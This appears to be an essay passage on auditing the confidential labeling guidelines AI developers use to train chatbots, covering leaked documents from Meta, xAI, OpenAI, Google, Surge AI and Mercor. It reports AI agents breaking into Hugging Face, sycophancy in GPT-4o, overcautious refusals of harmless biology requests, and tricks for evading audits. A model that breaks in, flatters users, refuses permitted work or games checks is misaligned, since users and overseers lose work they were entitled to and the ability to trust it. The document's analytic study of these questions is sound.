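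METR's own accounts show how this dependence can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from redacted non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, praised the work but refused to call it truly independent, because METR and Redwood's future access depended on OpenAI's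 goodwill.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* involved several companies, any of which could have withdrawn partway through. METR let them redact non-public information and disclosed the redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Without a law to compel them, the companies probably wouldn't have given METR the same material on stricter terms. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe its first studies of GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it had carried them out under nondisclosure agreements.

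The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), cited by Brundage and colleagues, ran an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The auditors also knew that someone would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

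Soot is easier to measure than a conflict between a guideline and a specification, and METR's reputation matters more to it than any single report. I still expect the same pressures to affect auditors of AI companies, particularly commercial firms that hope to be hired again.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A regulator that assigned auditors and paid them from a common levy would come closest to the Gujarat experiment.

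### Finding out whether a guideline is missing

Even a fully independent auditor may not see everything. The auditor has to confirm that the company has left out nothing important, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They could spot the gaps because they had other data to compare, which an auditor given only the guidelines would lack.

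*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests remedies including random sampling of records, systematic comparison of public and private documents, and rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. The following procedure illustrates how some of these ideas could apply to labeling guidelines. No developer is known to use it.

It relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash.

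1. Whenever the developer or vendor issues a guideline, rubric or written clarification, the developer publishes the file's hash in a dated public log. Each file includes a random string, so that outsiders can't confirm a guess about a short rubric.
2. The vendor attaches to every label the hash of the version that the labeler was using. Mercor already advises its clients to record the version.
3. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the complete set of labels, which prevents it from quietly substituting another set later.
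4. The auditor draws labels at random from that set and asks for the document behind each one. The developer must also produce a file for every hash in the log.
5. Independent experts judge some of the same answers again, following the guideline the developer has disclosed. The auditor compares their choices with the recorded labels.
6. The auditor picks labelers at random from the vendor's payment records and asks them privately whether anyone gave them other instructions.
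7. The auditor publishes the number of documents, the share of sampled labels with a matching document, any conflicts with the published specification, and a description of what the developer redacted.

The fourth step catches careless omissions. If a fraction $f$ of the labels has no matching document, a random sample of $n$ labels will include at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

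With 300 labels, the auditor has a 95% chance of noticing a gap that affects 1% of the data, but only a 26% chance if it affects 0.1%. An instruction to flatter the owner's other businesses might affect even less of the data. The auditor would do better to search for every comparison that mentions those businesses and sample from the results. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to do something similar by running automated classifiers over training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

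The fifth step matters because a dishonest developer could attach the hash of a harmless guideline to labels made under a secret one. Suppose the developer shows the auditor guideline A, under which labelers choose the ibuprofen dose 80% of the time, but actually used guideline B, under which they choose it 30% of the time. In 50 comparisons, the auditor would expect labelers to have chosen the dose about 40 times and would find about 15. If the developer had used B for only a tenth of the labels, the expected number would be 37 or 38, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need roughly 400 comparisons to be likely to detect it, even if the 80% figure were exact.

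Some deceptions would get past all seven steps. A manager could give instructions by phone to a few trusted labelers, or the developer could train on a second set of labels that it never logged. To rule out the second, auditors would need a reliable record of what went into each training run, which requires a level of audit that isn't yet feasible. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation for the legal publication Lawfare, called this kind of difficulty the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

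### What the public could check

People outside the company would still have to take most of an audit's findings on trust, but the log would give them something to check. For instance, it would help them trace a leaked guideline to its developer.

A journalist could calculate the leaked file's hash and see whether the developer had registered it, and when. The check would work only if the labeler's copy were identical to the registered file. It would fail if a vendor put a different watermark in each copy to trace leaks, unless the vendor registered every copy.

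The ibuprofen user would gain less. An auditor's finding that the medical guidelines are consistent with the Model Spec would not tell him whether the developer had asked for the referral, because a guideline that asks for it and one that doesn't may both be consistent with the Model Spec. The auditor could answer that question, but answering enough such questions would gradually reveal the guideline. A developer might accept this only for complaints about health or money.

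Confidential access therefore achieves some of the aims of publication much better than others. It works well for detecting hidden favoritism, where the public mainly needs to know whether someone competent has looked for it and found any. Researchers could also benefit if they were allowed to work with the text under similar terms. It helps much less when a patients' group objects to a rule on doses, since the group can't argue against wording that only the auditor has read.

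## Whether the hidden guidelines say more than the public documents

The dispute over who should read the guidelines matters much less if they only repeat what developers already publish. There is some reason to expect overlap at OpenAI, which said when it released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 that the text brought together documentation its staff were already using. But OpenAI claims only that the public version is consistent with its intentions, not that it is complete, so a labeling guideline could add a great deal without contradicting that claim.

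Outsiders can check such assurances mainly when guidelines leak. Some guidelines leaked in the past few years contain rules far more detailed than anything their developers had published, and in one case, at Meta, rules that contradicted the company's stated policy. Several of the best-known leaks can't be compared with public documents, either because nobody knows which model the leaked document was for or because the developer had published nothing specific enough.

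### Meta's rules on children

The contradiction at Meta is unusually well documented because the company confirmed that the leaked document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was real. Reuters reported on it on August 14, 2025. It covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the acceptable ones, so it isn't quite an annotation guideline. But Meta's staff and contractors were supposed to follow it when building and training the products, so a labeler's instructions would have had to be consistent with it.

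The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and prohibited only describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved them, according to the document. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company's policies prohibit content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors. He called the examples erroneous, but someone training a chatbot from the document would have had no way of knowing that.

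The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but a reader of that story could reasonably have blamed a faulty filter. The leak showed that Meta's own rules allowed it. Altman distinguished between a bug and a decision, and in this case it took a leaked document to tell which it was.

Most of the other passages that Reuters described added detail without clearly contradicting Meta's public statements. Meta let its assistant write false claims about a living person's health if it stated that they were untrue. Its ban on hate speech exempted some statements that demean people because of their race. It allowed images of violence against adults that stopped short of death or gore. The standards suggested answering one sexualized request about a pop star with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Nobody could have worked out these rules from a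 public promise to build safe products. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta had allowed some of this material.

Stone said Meta hadn't revised the other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to provide the updated document. As Willison argued, documents like this are among the best available guides to how a chatbot will behave, but part of this one was already out of date when Reuters published its story.

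### What xAI told its tutors

No contradiction as clear has emerged at xAI, partly because the company's public promises were so general. Anyone who followed the company knew roughly what kind of chatbot it wanted. Elon Musk said he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that favored truth over "political correctness", and xAI said Grok would answer questions that most other systems rejected.

Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, describes the document xAI used to teach its labelers, called tutors, how to judge Grok's answers. The reporter reviewed internal documents and spoke to seven current and former employees, whose identities the outlet confirmed. Five workers said that new tutors had to read the document, and current employees said xAI was still using it in early 2025. xAI didn't respond to questions about the document.

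The document lists ten points for tutors to prioritize, including being unbiased, not following popular narratives uncritically and not moralizing. It then marks sample answers as shining examples or violations of these points. If a user asks whether white people can be affected by racism, the answer must be "a hard yes". One sample answer instead described the effects of racism on marginalized groups, and the document marks it as a violation. Tutors also learned that Grok should avoid topics such as racism, Islamophobia, antisemitism and climate activism unless a user raised them.

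Four workers thought the training heavily favored right-wing beliefs, though one with earlier experience in the industry called it "very normal work". The written rules leave room for both views. Grok was supposed to avoid imposing an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, but also to avoid claiming that both sides had merit when they didn't. On a political question, the tutor's judgment depends largely on which rule seems more relevant. "Truth-seeking" doesn't settle the matter, because people on both sides of most political arguments believe they have the truth. A developer whose public promises are this vague can adopt almost any guideline without contradicting them, so it deserves little credit for being consistent with them.

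Examples can also convey preferences that no written rule contains. For Project Aurora, which aimed to improve Grok's handling of images, tutors saw eight generated pictures per prompt and chose at least two. Four of the ten example pictures xAI gave them were explicitly political, including the financier George Soros in hell and cats with signs supporting Donald Trump. Workers said the images they judged came from users' requests on X, which may explain the subject matter. Still, a tutor could easily have used those examples to infer preferences that xAI never wrote down.

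xAI later began publishing Grok's system prompts. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, quotes two of them from July 2025. One had Grok assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other had it not avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Both resemble the tutors' rule about popular narratives. A reader of the published prompts would have had a fair idea of the attitude xAI wanted, but would not have learned which answers about racism counted as violations. And because the prompts date from months after Business Insider's report and xAI was changing them daily at the time, they can't show whether the public and confidential instructions agreed at any given moment.

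xAI's confidential document and OpenAI's public one both address whether misgendering someone would be worse than a nuclear war, a question critics of "woke" chatbots liked to ask. According to The Verge, OpenAI used a version of it in a revision of the Model Spec, and wanted ChatGPT to accept misgendering someone if that would prevent mass casualties. xAI told its tutors that a good answer would call misgendering hurtful and disrespectful but explain that the scale of harm was very different. The two companies reached almost the same conclusion, but only OpenAI published it, so the rule's sensitivity probably had little to do with xAI's secrecy.

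### OpenAI's Project Lily

Outsiders got a partial view of OpenAI's instructions in September 2026. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating possible replies. He had seen instruction guides, the rating system, Slack conversations, and users' prompts. OpenAI answered his questions about how it removes personal information before contractors see the prompts, so the project's existence isn't in serious doubt.

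Contractors read a user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. According to one guide, an excellent reply understands the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. The contractors also train ChatGPT not to flatter users or present itself as human.

On flattery, at least, the guides agree with what OpenAI had published, so an outsider could learn what OpenAI intended without a leak. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a model that tries to understand the user's goals and gives critical feedback when appropriate. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, points out that GPT-4o broke a rule already in the Model Spec when an April 2025 update made it excessively sycophantic.

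The guides may well say more than the Model Spec about harder cases, such as how warm a reply should be when a user is both upset and wrong, but the lines Cox quotes don't show this. He withheld the prompts to protect his sources, and the few published sentences are not enough to establish that the rest of the text agrees with the specification. The materials also don't identify the model the contractors were training, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that summarized his report.

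The report's main news was that contractors sometimes see a summary of a user's past requests to the chatbot, which can include where the user lives, and that some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. The summary can affect the labels, because a labeler who has read it may understand a request differently from one who sees only the prompt. The Model Spec describes how the model should behave, so it is unlikely to cover what labelers can see.

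### Rules for the people doing the rating

Some leaked instructions concern the labelers more than the model. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal correspondence about a rule change from Google for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, who were rating answers from Google's Gemini models. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives both versions of the rule. Under the old rule, contractors were supposed to skip a task if they lacked crucial expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. Under the new one, they were not supposed to skip prompts that required specialized knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the expertise.

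The old rule let a contractor with no scientific training skip a question about a rare heart condition, but the new one would require the same person to rate the answer. Contractors could now skip a question only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. One contractor asked whether the change would reduce accuracy, since the point of skipping had been to pass the question to someone better qualified.

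OpenAI's rule for InstructGPT had been much closer to Google's old rule. But Google had used non-experts on specialist questions before. In a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune in July 2023, contractors for Bard described judging answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise.

It is harder to say that the new rule contradicted anything Google had told the public. Digitpatrox's *Google's contractors told to evaluate Gemini responses outside their expertise* describes a mismatch between the rule and Google's statement that it worked with "trusted testers and external experts". But that statement concerns safety training, prototypes and risk assessments. Google didn't promise that a cardiologist would rate every answer about the heart, and it could have been running separate projects with real specialists. The leaked rule does show that a developer can use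 experts without having them judge all of its specialist answers. A user would need to know what share the experts judged, which Google hasn't published.

Google replied that contractors' ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, and it says much the same about its search raters' scores. The reply doesn't explain how the ratings affect Gemini indirectly. If Google uses them only to measure progress, an unqualified rater could make a bad medical answer look like an improvement, but the rating wouldn't train the model to give that answer. The mistake would still matter if Google relied on the ratings when deciding which version to release.

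Other rules concern cheating. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects, some of which may involve more than ten thousand people. Reviewers must look for signs that a labeler used AI, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast work, but must not use detection software or tell the labeler what made them suspicious, since a labeler who knew the signs could avoid them. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit labelers from using language models to complete projects. The general rule is therefore public, but even most of the workforce was not meant to know how it is enforced. Developers could withhold pages like these without hiding anything about how they want a model to behave.

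### Leaks that can't be compared

The largest accidental exposure of guidelines, at Scale AI, gives outsiders little evidence about whether hidden and public documents differ. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) recounts a June 2025 Business Insider report that covered 85 Google Docs. At least seven were Google's manuals for Bard, some still carrying Google's branding. Others described at least ten xAI projects, including Project Xylophone, whose 700 prompts covered a wide range of subjects. Meta's files included audio clips for training chatbots to speak and standards for how expressive the speech should be.

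Scale didn't dispute that the files were its own. It said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't reply. Outsiders could edit some of the files, so a downloaded copy might not match what labelers had received. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with them, but a careful comparison would need a copy from Scale or its client.

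Google's public account of Bard was too general to compare with seven manuals. Google explained that Bard checked its draft replies against "predetermined safety parameters", ranked those that passed by quality, and improved with human feedback. Google didn't define quality there, so a manual that did would have added to the account without contradicting it. Google did make at least one specific claim about Bard's training when it denied a former engineer's allegation that it had used data from ChatGPT, as TechRadar's *Google denies that Bard AI copied ChatGPT’s homework* reported. A complete set of manuals could help check a denial like that by showing what material contractors had worked from.

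Nobody outside Surge AI knows whose rules were in its safety document. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes the 83-page "Updated Safety Guidance", also in a public Google Doc, which Surge took down after the magazine contacted it. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". Surge last updated it on July 16, 2024, only a year before the article, but could have written most of it earlier. Surge has worked for Google and OpenAI, among others, but the article doesn't connect the document to any client's model.

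Surge's rule on medical questions is close to guideline B in the ibuprofen example. Medical advice is "always prohibited", and the chatbot should refer the user to a healthcare professional. A labeler following this rule would probably prefer the response that gives a referral to the one that gives the dose, though she could argue that repeating a leaflet is information, not advice. Meta's standards were looser, at least in the wording Reuters reported. They ruled out definitive healthcare advice with phrases such as "I recommend", which would seem to allow a chatbot to state the leaflet's maximum. Under OpenAI's first draft of the Model Spec, which was public when Surge last updated its guidance, models were supposed to give medical information without regulated advice. If OpenAI had commissioned Surge's document, the two would at least appear to conflict, but the client is unknown, so the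 comparison shows only that two companies differ.

Leaked rules are also easy to misread when nobody knows their purpose. Surge's document classifies claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that leaving this off the list of dangerous topics reflects a belief that technology solves problems. The classification seems more likely to reflect the labelers' task. They were sorting chatbot replies by whether the content was dangerous, and a reply about an AI takeover doesn't normally help anyone hurt people. The label therefore doesn't show whether Surge thinks a takeover is possible.

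The breach at Mercor in March 2026 may have exposed far more than either of these leaks, but its contents remain unclear. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes. ajing (2026), in *Mercor breach what leaked about AI training*, a blog post based on public reports rather than the stolen files, relays a claim that the files include rubrics and preference labels produced for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other companies. The Next Web (2026) wrote more cautiously that the breach may have exposed labeling protocols. Mercor confirmed the hack, and TechCrunch reviewed a sample with references to Slack data and videos that apparently showed Mercor's AI systems talking to its workers, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Meta paused its work with Mercor. None of these reports provides a text that can be compared with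 a published specification.

The data was reportedly on sale for $1 million to any number of buyers. That is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, which ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* puts at more than $1.5 million. An unscrupulous competitor could easily have afforded it, but few universities would let a researcher buy stolen files containing workers' personal information. If the claims about the contents are true, the guidelines were available to the competitors developers most wanted to keep out, while the public still couldn't see them.

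| Leaked document | Date of the document and of its exposure | Evidence that it is genuine | Closest public text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's content standards | In use in 2025; August 2025 | Meta confirmed it | Meta's stated policy on children | Contradiction on children, added detail elsewhere |
| xAI's document for tutors | In use in early 2025; February 2025 | Employees with confirmed identities | Musk's and xAI's promises about Grok | Added detail |
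| OpenAI's Project Lily guides | Apparently current; September 2026 | Cox saw them, and OpenAI answered questions about the project | The Model Spec | Agreement on flattery; most of the text is still private |
| Google's rule on skipping prompts | December 2024; the same month | TechCrunch saw the correspondence | A statement about external experts | No clear promise to compare |
| Google's Bard manuals | Before Google dropped the name in February 2024; June 2025 | Scale restricted access to its files | Google's general account of Bard | Public text too vague |
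| Surge AI's safety guidance | Last update July 2024; July 2025 | Surge acknowledged it | Unknown, since no client is known | No comparison possible |
| Files from the Mercor breach | Unknown; March 2026 | Mercor confirmed a breach | Unknown | No comparison possible |

### Why the leaks are a poor sample

Only three of these cases can be compared, even roughly, with a public text on the model's behavior, and one of the three includes a contradiction. Labelers have more reason to risk their jobs by leaking a shocking document than a dull one, and journalists have more reason to write about it, so these cases don't show that a third of all guidelines contradict what their developers publish.

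A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let $c$ be the true share of guidelines that contradict a public document, and suppose that such a guideline is $k$ times as likely as any other to leak and make the news. The share among reported cases, $c'$, then satisfies

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=k\,\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With one contradiction in three cases, the left side is 1/2. If contradictory guidelines are ten times as likely as others to make the news, the true share is about 5%. But companies may guard their most damaging rules more closely. If that makes contradictory guidelines half as likely as others to come out, the true share is 50%. Nobody knows $k$, and even if it were known, three cases would be too few for a good estimate of the true share.

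Journalists also report only some of the rules in each document. Reuters described perhaps a few dozen from more than 200 pages, and Inc. fewer from 83. They naturally chose the strangest. The remaining pages might restate public policy almost word for word, or they might contain hundreds of decisions that users would care about but wouldn't make good headlines. Facebook kept most of its specific moderation rules internal after it published its guidelines, which suggests that the second possibility is realistic.

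Some of the documents, like the Bard manuals, were old by the time outsiders saw them. The more recent leaks are better evidence about current models, but they don't show that a document affected a particular released model. Business Insider's sources linked the tutors' document to Grok in general, not to a specific version. Labelers can also ignore instructions, and one contractor told Cox he sometimes did so on purpose.

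The leaks are fairly good evidence that labeling guidelines contain decisions an outsider couldn't derive from the developer's public statements, at least where those statements are short. Meta and xAI are clear examples. The evidence is much weaker for a developer with a long public specification. The leaked OpenAI guides agree with the Model Spec as far as anyone can tell, but the published excerpts cover broad qualities such as warmth and accuracy, where disagreement was unlikely.

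### A comparison that would settle it

An independent reader could answer the question for one released model by comparing every guideline the developer used in training with the public specification in force at the time. *SpecEval* records that OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February and April 2025, and OpenAI has revised it since. A guideline from January 2025 might conflict with the April version but have agreed with the version in force when labelers used it.

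The reader would draw a random sample of rulings from the guidelines, where a ruling is any sentence or example that makes one answer better than another. For each ruling, the reader would show the user's question and the two answers to several people who had seen only the public specification, and ask them which answer is better under the specification or whether it doesn't settle the matter. If they choose the answer that is better under the ruling, the ruling was already public in substance. If they can't decide, the ruling adds something to the specification. If they confidently choose the other answer, the two documents may conflict, and the reader should give the developer a chance to explain before reporting a contradiction.

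Suppose the reader samples 300 rulings, and people predict 210 correctly, can't decide on 87 and confidently get 3 wrong. The guidelines would then add something in 29% of cases and appear to contradict the specification in 1%. Even if the sample contained no contradictions, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the auditor's random sample of labels.

One ruling on medicine doses matters more than fifty on bullet points, so a single percentage could hide what people most want to know. The reader should sample medical, political and commercial rulings separately and report the result for each. The reader should also search deliberately, as in an audit, for any instruction to favor the developer's own products.

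Some public commitments also concern the developer's motives. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Model Spec includes promises about training intent, such as a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. A reader can't tell from a biased answer whether anybody intended the bias. To check such a promise, the reader would need the reasons behind a ruling as well as its wording, and might have to ask the staff who wrote it.

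The sample should also include models that a company uses only internally. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* raises the worry that a developer could publish an admirable specification for the models its customers use while training its internal models to serve the company's interests. None of the leaks described here concerns an internal model, and a comparison limited to public products would miss such a case.

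## Whether the guidelines determine what the model does

A full comparison of a developer's guidelines with its published specification would show what the developer asked for. That is nearly enough for some purposes, such as checking a promise about the developer's motives. But an auditor who wants to predict how a model will behave also needs to know whether the guidelines affected it. Labelers may interpret the guidelines differently or ignore them, the reward model may learn something else from their choices, and other training signals may outweigh both the labels and the reward model.

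### How often labelers agree

If an instruction is precise and labelers follow it, two of them should usually choose the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a separate group who produced none of it agreed about 77% of the time. Two labelers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the instruction caused it, since most people would reject an obviously bad answer without reading any guideline.

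Experts can disagree even when they apply written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people who had checked whether medical and scientific answers met specific criteria. The judges scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". According to the paper, human graders agree with each other about as well on HealthBench, whose graders were physicians, and on PRBench, a similar test for law and finance. This implies that experts who read the same criterion and the same answer still differ in a noticeable minority of cases, though the figure isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's percentages.

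*SpecEval* found much weaker agreement among three paid annotators, recruited through the research platform Prolific, who judged whether 60 answers complied with statements from OpenAI's Model Spec. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 between pairs of annotators. Kappa was low partly because most of the answers were compliant. If two raters each pass 90% of answers, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Still, the annotators mostly disagreed about which answers were noncompliant, and an auditor would want to find those answers.

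Labelers who depart from a guideline at random weaken its effect but don't reverse it. Suppose a quarter of the labelers in the ibuprofen example ignore their guideline and pick answers at random. By the earlier formula, the model trained under guideline A would give the dose about 87% of the time instead of 94%, and the model trained under guideline B would give it 22% of the time instead of 16%. A reader could still predict from the guidelines which model was more forthcoming. Errors that mostly go in one direction distort the model's behavior more, because they don't cancel out.

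### Labelers who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had given conflicting ratings to nearly the same material. They used two public datasets, PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the two ratings as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

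One PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. This inconsistency matters more than that of a PRISM annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, because few people have a considered view on how a chatbot should greet them.

The less consistent half of the annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. A developer could therefore give two groups of labelers the same instruction to mark harmful requests and get noticeably different labels. It would also struggle to screen out inconsistent labelers in advance, because demographic, political and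 psychological traits explained almost none of the variation.

Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half of the 13-point gap that the paper's abstract presents as the effect of filtering. The PluriHarms comparison uses only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap in the ratings was sometimes correct. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

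Both datasets record people's own judgments, not how they apply a developer's rules. A guideline that classed any request to disable a reactor's safety systems as harmful would probably have prevented the worst contradiction. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when a guideline is vague or doesn't cover a case than of how well labelers follow a clear one. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a trained reward model.

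### Whose judgment a label records

Labelers who disagree may still be following the guideline, because the developer may have wanted each labeler's own opinion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labelers can play.

Under *extension*, labelers apply the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to decide itself. They should answer as the developer would, and it can overrule them. Under *evidence*, labelers tell the developer something it doesn't know, such as whether a medical claim is true or what a community finds offensive, so ignoring them would be irrational. Under *authority*, labelers decide how the model should behave, and the developer has reason to comply even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this kind of authority, but a random or representative group might if the developer consents.

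The first three columns of the table follow Coyne, with the questions slightly adapted, and the last applies his distinction to outside access.

| Role of the labelers | A question that fits it | How the developer might check the labels | What an outsider learns from the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the developer's own answers | Much of what the developer wanted |
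| Evidence | Given what you know, is this dose correct? | By agreement between labelers, if the question is factual | What the developer asked the experts, but not what they replied |
| Authority | Should the system be able to give this answer? | By whether the labelers are representative | Which decision the developer handed over, and on what terms |

xAI's tutors were extending the company's judgment when they learned that one answer about racism had to be "a hard yes". A pharmacist whose guideline tells her to choose "the more clinically appropriate answer" is supplying evidence. Her training settles whether the model should give the ibuprofen dose, and an auditor who read the guideline would not find the decision there. The auditor would need to see her labels, or at least know how the developer chose her.

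Hiring experts can therefore make guidelines less informative. Rubrics partly reverse this, because the expert has to write down what a good answer contains.

Coyne recommends that developers split labeling into separate dimensions and choose the most suitable role for labelers in each. An auditor could divide a medical guideline in the same way. Whether 1,200 milligrams is the correct maximum depends on evidence, but whether to state it before asking about kidney disease may be company policy. How a developer checks labels also suggests which role the labelers have. If it rejects labels that differ from its own answers, the labelers are extending its judgment, even if the instructions invite them to use their own. Commercial projects in which reviewers grade labelers against a fixed sheet, as Mercor advises, probably tend to use labelers this way.

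### Other influences on the model

Clear guidelines and careful labelers don't guarantee that the reward model learns the intended rule. Reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length, formatting and annotators' biases, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards*. InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin may have arisen this way.

Another training signal, such as ratings by users, who don't follow any guidelines, can also overpower the labels. This is apparently how GPT-4o became sycophantic in spite of the Model Spec. According to *SpecEval*, OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback. OpenAI itself explained that it had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

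A small change in weighting can reverse which answer the total reward favors, even if the guideline stays the same. Suppose that under guideline B, the labelers' reward model scores the pharmacist referral 0.85 higher than the dose, while users' ratings favor the dose by 1.5. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the referral still leads by about 0.15. At 40%, the dose leads by 0.09.

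Some behavior comes from outside the model, so an auditor would not find its cause in the labeling guidelines. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4 refused harmless biology requests, including one for a plan to study synthetic biology. They attribute these refusals to a separate classifier that Anthropic had deployed with the model to block dangerous biological content.

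### How closely models follow published specifications

Outsiders can't measure how well models follow private guidelines, so the closest available substitute is how well they follow public ones. *SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers on 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main comparison, a model from each of these three developers answered the prompts for its developer's document, then judged whether its own answers complied. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

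Google's score is weak evidence of whether written rules work, because the rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Google may never have trained Gemini on them. Some of the other failures reflect badly worded rules. For example, OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked down models that gave detailed CPR instructions to someone whose friend lay unconscious by a pool.

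A model may also follow a document without having learned from it. Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did, though Anthropic presumably didn't train them on it. Much of the specification describes behavior any developer would want.

Guidelines are more likely to have shaped a model's behavior when the model follows an unusual rule. OpenAI's specification said that a refusal should typically be a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. OpenAI's models mostly refused this way, while most other developers' models gave longer refusals. The rule therefore probably influenced training, unless OpenAI wrote it to describe a habit its models already had.

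To study hard cases, Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had AI models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests, and their answers differed substantially in over 70,000 cases.

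The researchers then had three AI judges check five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, all five models passed in 76% and all five failed in about 1%. In 1,000 scenarios on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed, all five passed in only 18% and all five failed in 5%.

OpenAI meant all five models to follow the Model Spec, so something other than its text caused their disagreements. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all five refused to explain how to make a gun, but some offered other safety advice and others offered nothing. The judges passed every answer. A labeling guideline could easily specify which refusal is better, but the Model Spec apparently didn't.

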